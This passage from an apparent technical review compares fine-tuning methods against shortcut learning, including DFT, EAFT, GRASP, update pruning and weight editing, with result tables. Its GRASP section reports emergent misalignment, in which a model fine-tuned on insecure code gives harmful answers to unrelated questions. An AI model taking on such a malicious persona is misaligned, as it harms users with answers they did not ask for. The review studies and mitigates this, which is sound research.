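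ShortcutScore detected shortcut samples less well than the plain confidence filter, with an F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.69. If all the samples labelled by the shortcut rule count as shortcut samples, flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.82. The gain in accuracy probably comes more from the validation gradient's effect on training than from accurate detection.

Loss variance needs no validation set that follows the true rule, which helps when nobody knows what the shortcut is. But it cannot distinguish samples that every model gets right from those that every model gets wrong. Gradient alignment could do so in principle, because the gradients of correctly labelled exceptions should point in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient, while the gradients of mislabelled samples should point away from it. No experiment has compared the two detectors on the same data.

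On the small model, ShortcutScore took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with billions of weights, each sample's gradient has billions of entries, and $R$ requires a separate gradient norm for every token. The amount of computation it would need on large models is therefore uncertain.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

Several recent objectives for large models weight each token separately. The best known is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In those terms, ordinary fine-tuning gives a reward only for reproducing the training answer, multiplied by one over the probability of that answer. An answer that the model finds very unlikely therefore has a very large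 effect. DFT cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability $p_t$:

$$L_{DFT} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. DFT reduces the influence of unlikely tokens, while focal loss and the other methods that discount confident samples do the opposite. Wu and colleagues note this contrast and argue that underfitting was once the main problem, whereas large models are more likely to memorise their training data.

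Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) uses a different weight. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, calculate the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, $H_t$, and divide it by its maximum:

$$L_{EAFT} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p_t$$

The weight is near 1 when the model's prediction is uncertain and near 0 when it is confident, whether or not the prediction is correct. Diao and colleagues want to suppress what they call confident conflicts, where the model assigns high probability to one token but the training answer contains another. In their example, the model predicts "ball" but the training answer is "truncated icosahedron". They argue that forcing the model to fit such tokens damages its existing knowledge.

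The next table shows the push on the correct token's score under each objective for three constructed tokens. In the first two rows, the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each. In the third, it gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each. The focal-loss column treats the weight as fixed.

| The model's prediction | Ordinary loss | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | DFT | EAFT |
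|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Unsure | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

EAFT, like focal loss, gives less weight to tokens that the model confidently gets right. But both DFT and EAFT nearly ignore tokens that the model confidently gets wrong, as it does when an example is an exception to a shortcut it has learned. For example, a model that has learned the overlap rule confidently predicts "entailment" for the pair about the doctor and the actor, so both objectives would greatly weaken the correction.

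The earlier example of 100 samples, where the shortcut is right 90 times, shows the effect on the shortcut itself. If the model gives the shortcut's label a probability $q$, the total push towards that label with DFT is

$$90\,q(1-q) - 10\,(1-q)\,q = 80\,q(1-q)$$

This is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so under DFT the model's confidence in the shortcut keeps rising towards 1. With the ordinary loss it stops at 0.9. An entropy weight doesn't change that limit, because the model makes the same prediction for all 100 samples and they all get the same weight. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves more generally that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common token in the data for a given context.

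### When to discount unlikely tokens

DFT works well on tasks the model already partly knows. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with the ordinary loss and to 31.6% with DFT. The DFT-trained model gave its lowest probabilities mostly to punctuation and connecting words such as "let" and "the". There are many ways to phrase a correct solution, and a model gains little from memorising one of them.

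Weighting each token separately was essential. When Wu and colleagues instead weighted whole answers by their probability, the average was 15.8%, no better than before training. Adjusting for answer length raised it to 17.2%.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real search queries, DFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, whereas the ordinary loss raised it to 36.6%. A model has to learn an unfamiliar fact from tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT gives those tokens less weight. Wu and colleagues also warn that their method may not suit hard examples.

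Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this pattern systematically. They compared objectives of the form

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which approaches the ordinary loss as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and has the same gradient as DFT at $\alpha = 1$. To estimate how much a model already knew, they measured the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The table shows one model for each kind of task, with scores in percent.

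| Task | Average probability before training | Model | Ordinary loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading words drawn with text characters | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well as DFT on mathematics, which supports the view that the unlikely tokens there were mostly noise. However, the unlikely tokens in the puzzles contained nearly everything the model needed to learn.

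Even on mathematics, DFT's advantage depends on the training setup. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 solutions written by a much larger model, keeping only those with correct answers. The table gives average percentage scores on three mathematics tests and three general tests.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary loss | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
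| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |

DFT was worse than the ordinary loss on mathematics for all three models. Cleaner training solutions may have left DFT fewer noisy tokens to suppress, though the starting models also differed from those in the earlier study. EAFT nearly matched the ordinary loss on mathematics and preserved more of the models' general ability. But forgetting is a different problem from shortcut learning, and none of these tests was designed so that a cue that predicted the answer in training would stop predicting it.

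Whether to discount unlikely tokens therefore depends on why the model assigns them low probability. If the model has already learned the task and the training answer is wrong or just phrased differently, discounting is sensible. If the model's confidence comes from a shortcut, the unlikely tokens are the ones that could correct it. Probability alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about hard reasoning steps and noisy tokens. BERT-era methods had the same difficulty telling exceptions from mislabelled samples.

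Before fine-tuning, a token's probability reflects what the model learned in pretraining. But DFT recalculates its weights throughout training, so a shortcut learned in the first few hundred steps is soon weighted as if it were knowledge from pretraining. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, a variant described in *PriFT* (2026), adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the pretrained one. This could limit the problem, but only if the reference model had not already learned the shortcut.

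None of these studies tests uncertainty-based softening as RMC uses it. EAFT comes closest, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it changes how much each token counts and keeps a single correct token as the target. Its results therefore do not show whether softening a teacher's targets by sample uncertainty would reduce shortcut learning in models of that size.

### GRASP and emergent misalignment

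Other remedies change the model's weights or gradients without scoring individual samples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, GRASP, to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to general questions.

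Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as a form of shortcut learning. The people who built the dataset asked another model for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer might write it. Every sample therefore combines a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who means harm). Nothing in the data separates the two, so the model can fit it by becoming more likely to adopt the persona everywhere:

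$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\text{persona } r} P(y \mid x, r)\,P(r \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning raises $P(r \mid x)$ for the malicious persona even when the prompt $x$ is unrelated to code. An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation, because the broad misalignment did not appear when they presented similar insecure code as teaching material.

GRASP first fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the ordinary way. It then splits the resulting change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

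$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds to one direction in its output, $u_i$. GRASP assumes that the largest part represents the persona, because every sample pushes the weights the same way on it, while a varied task spreads its effect over many parts. It then discards the fine-tuned model and trains again from the start. This time it removes the suspect direction from every gradient $g$:

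$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\ u_1 v_1^\top\rangle\,u_1 v_1^\top$$

The pretrained weights do not change along this direction. This is a sensible precaution because BERT's better answers on HANS depend on the same attention heads that detect word overlap.

The main test used a coding model with 32 billion weights, which answered eight general questions 100 times each. All figures in the table are percentages. Task performance is how often the model writes vulnerable code when asked to complete a program, which was 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning.

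| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Removing a labelled concept from activations (CAFT-PCA) | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Projection with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
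| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance without labels for the persona. Zero cases in 800 answers would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%, and eight questions cover few of the situations in which a persona might appear. The large difference between the first two columns for ordinary LoRA suggests that most of the answers judged misaligned were incoherent.

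Two tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights gave smaller improvements. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced its misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. When it was trained on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, GRASP cut its political drift by more than half. With GRASP, the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5, which was better than the 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

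GRASP depends on the persona being present in every sample and affecting the weights more than any single part of the task does. Word overlap in MNLI does not clearly meet this condition, since many samples lack the cue and a few contradict it. If the task had the largest effect on the weights, GRASP would remove part of it.

### Removing the smallest parts of the update

Sun and Troitskii use the same decomposition but remove the smallest parts of each $\Delta W$ instead of the largest. They do this after fine-tuning all of a model's weights, with no further training. They measured the gap in accuracy between the groups where the shortcut holds and those where it fails. Across three models and four datasets, the best settings, which kept 5% to 20% of the parts, reduced this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. (The abstract says the gap shrank "by up to 5×", which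 would be a reduction of 80%.)

Sun and Troitskii propose that consistent features of the task produce the largest parts of the update, and that weaker regularities, such as shortcuts, end up in the smaller parts. When they removed the largest parts instead of the smaller ones, accuracy collapsed before the gap closed. But discarding most of an update also moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it had not learned the shortcut. They acknowledge that this could account for some of the improvement.

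The method itself needs no labels for the shortcut, but choosing how much to discard does require them. The best setting for each model and dataset was chosen using results on groups defined by the shortcut.

GRASP finds the unwanted feature in the largest part of the update, while Sun and Troitskii find it in the smallest parts. The data may explain the difference, since the malicious persona is in every sample of insecure code, whereas the shortcuts in MNLI and CivilComments are less consistent. When Sun and Troitskii planted a marker that perfectly predicted the label, removing the small parts no longer separated the shortcut from the task. The type of fine-tuning also differs, and Sun and Troitskii suggest that LoRA forces task and shortcut into the same few directions. A developer who does not know how consistent a shortcut is would not know whether to remove the largest part of the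 update or the smallest parts.

### Separating the shortcut from the task

Singh's remedy requires a known shortcut. At intervals during training, Singh fits two linear probes to the model's internal vectors. One predicts the task label and the other predicts whether the shortcut is present. Their weight vectors, $w_c$ and $w_s$, give a measure of entanglement:

$$CDRE = \left|\frac{w_c^\top w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}\right|$$

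A value near 0 means the two directions are almost unrelated, and a value near 1 means they nearly coincide. The measure shows whether the model represents a cue in the same way as the answer, whereas the probes of Mendelson and Belinkov measure how easily the cue can be found. Singh adds a penalty on this overlap to the training loss.

When 99% of training samples supported the shortcut, the penalty raised Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences from 69.6% to 79.6% and Gemma's from 61.2% to 71.2%. On the balanced MNLI set, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% for Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% for Gemma. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. The results also come from a single random seed, so they need replication before anyone relies on them.

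Singh tried a third cue, a speaker's name that differed between positive and negative sentences. The penalty did not help with this cue, which Singh attributes to low entanglement. But a shortcut can do harm even when entanglement is low. In the experiment with 2,000 sentences, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the name than with it, twice the gap for word overlap, although its entanglement was in a similar range for both cues.

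Just Train Twice did little better than ordinary training in the same tests. On the capitalised sentences, Llama's first run got only 7 of 10,000 training samples wrong, so the second run had almost no samples to emphasise. Any method that relies on finding errors will have this problem when a shortcut is almost always right.

### Editing the weights of a finished model

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and irrelevant information in a question can mislead them. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that changes a model after all training is complete. Fu and colleagues collect up to 20 mathematics problems that the model solves correctly but gets wrong once they add an irrelevant condition. They compare the model's internal activations on the two versions to find directions associated with the mistake. They tested the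 method on five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

One direction comes from the tokens whose predictions change most when the condition is added to the same written solution. The other comes from the average over two separately written solutions. SWEET then finds the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to each direction $d$ and edits their output weights:

$$W' = (I - d\,d^\top)\,W$$

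This removes a component's contribution along $d$ and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Averaged over five benchmarks and all five models, accuracy on problems with distractors rose from 53.7% to 65.5%. Accuracy on the original problems also rose, from 65.2% to 67.2%, though some individual scores fell.

Much of this gain may come from shorter reasoning. SEAL, a method for reducing overthinking, reached 62.7% on the problems with distractors, a gain about three quarters as large as SWEET's. The tests cut off answers at 16,384 tokens, so a model that spends fewer tokens rechecking its reasoning is also more likely to finish. SWEET also seems to reduce the use of irrelevant information. A language model compared solutions from before and after editing and found less use of the irrelevant condition in 52.8% of cases and more in 3.4%.

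A model can be misled by an irrelevant condition without having learned a cue from a particular fine-tuning dataset. Fu and colleagues did not trace the behaviour to any training samples, and they tested only mathematics problems with added information. To use the method on a shortcut such as word overlap, a developer would need pairs of prompts that differ in the cue but have the same correct answer, so they would again have to know the shortcut in advance.
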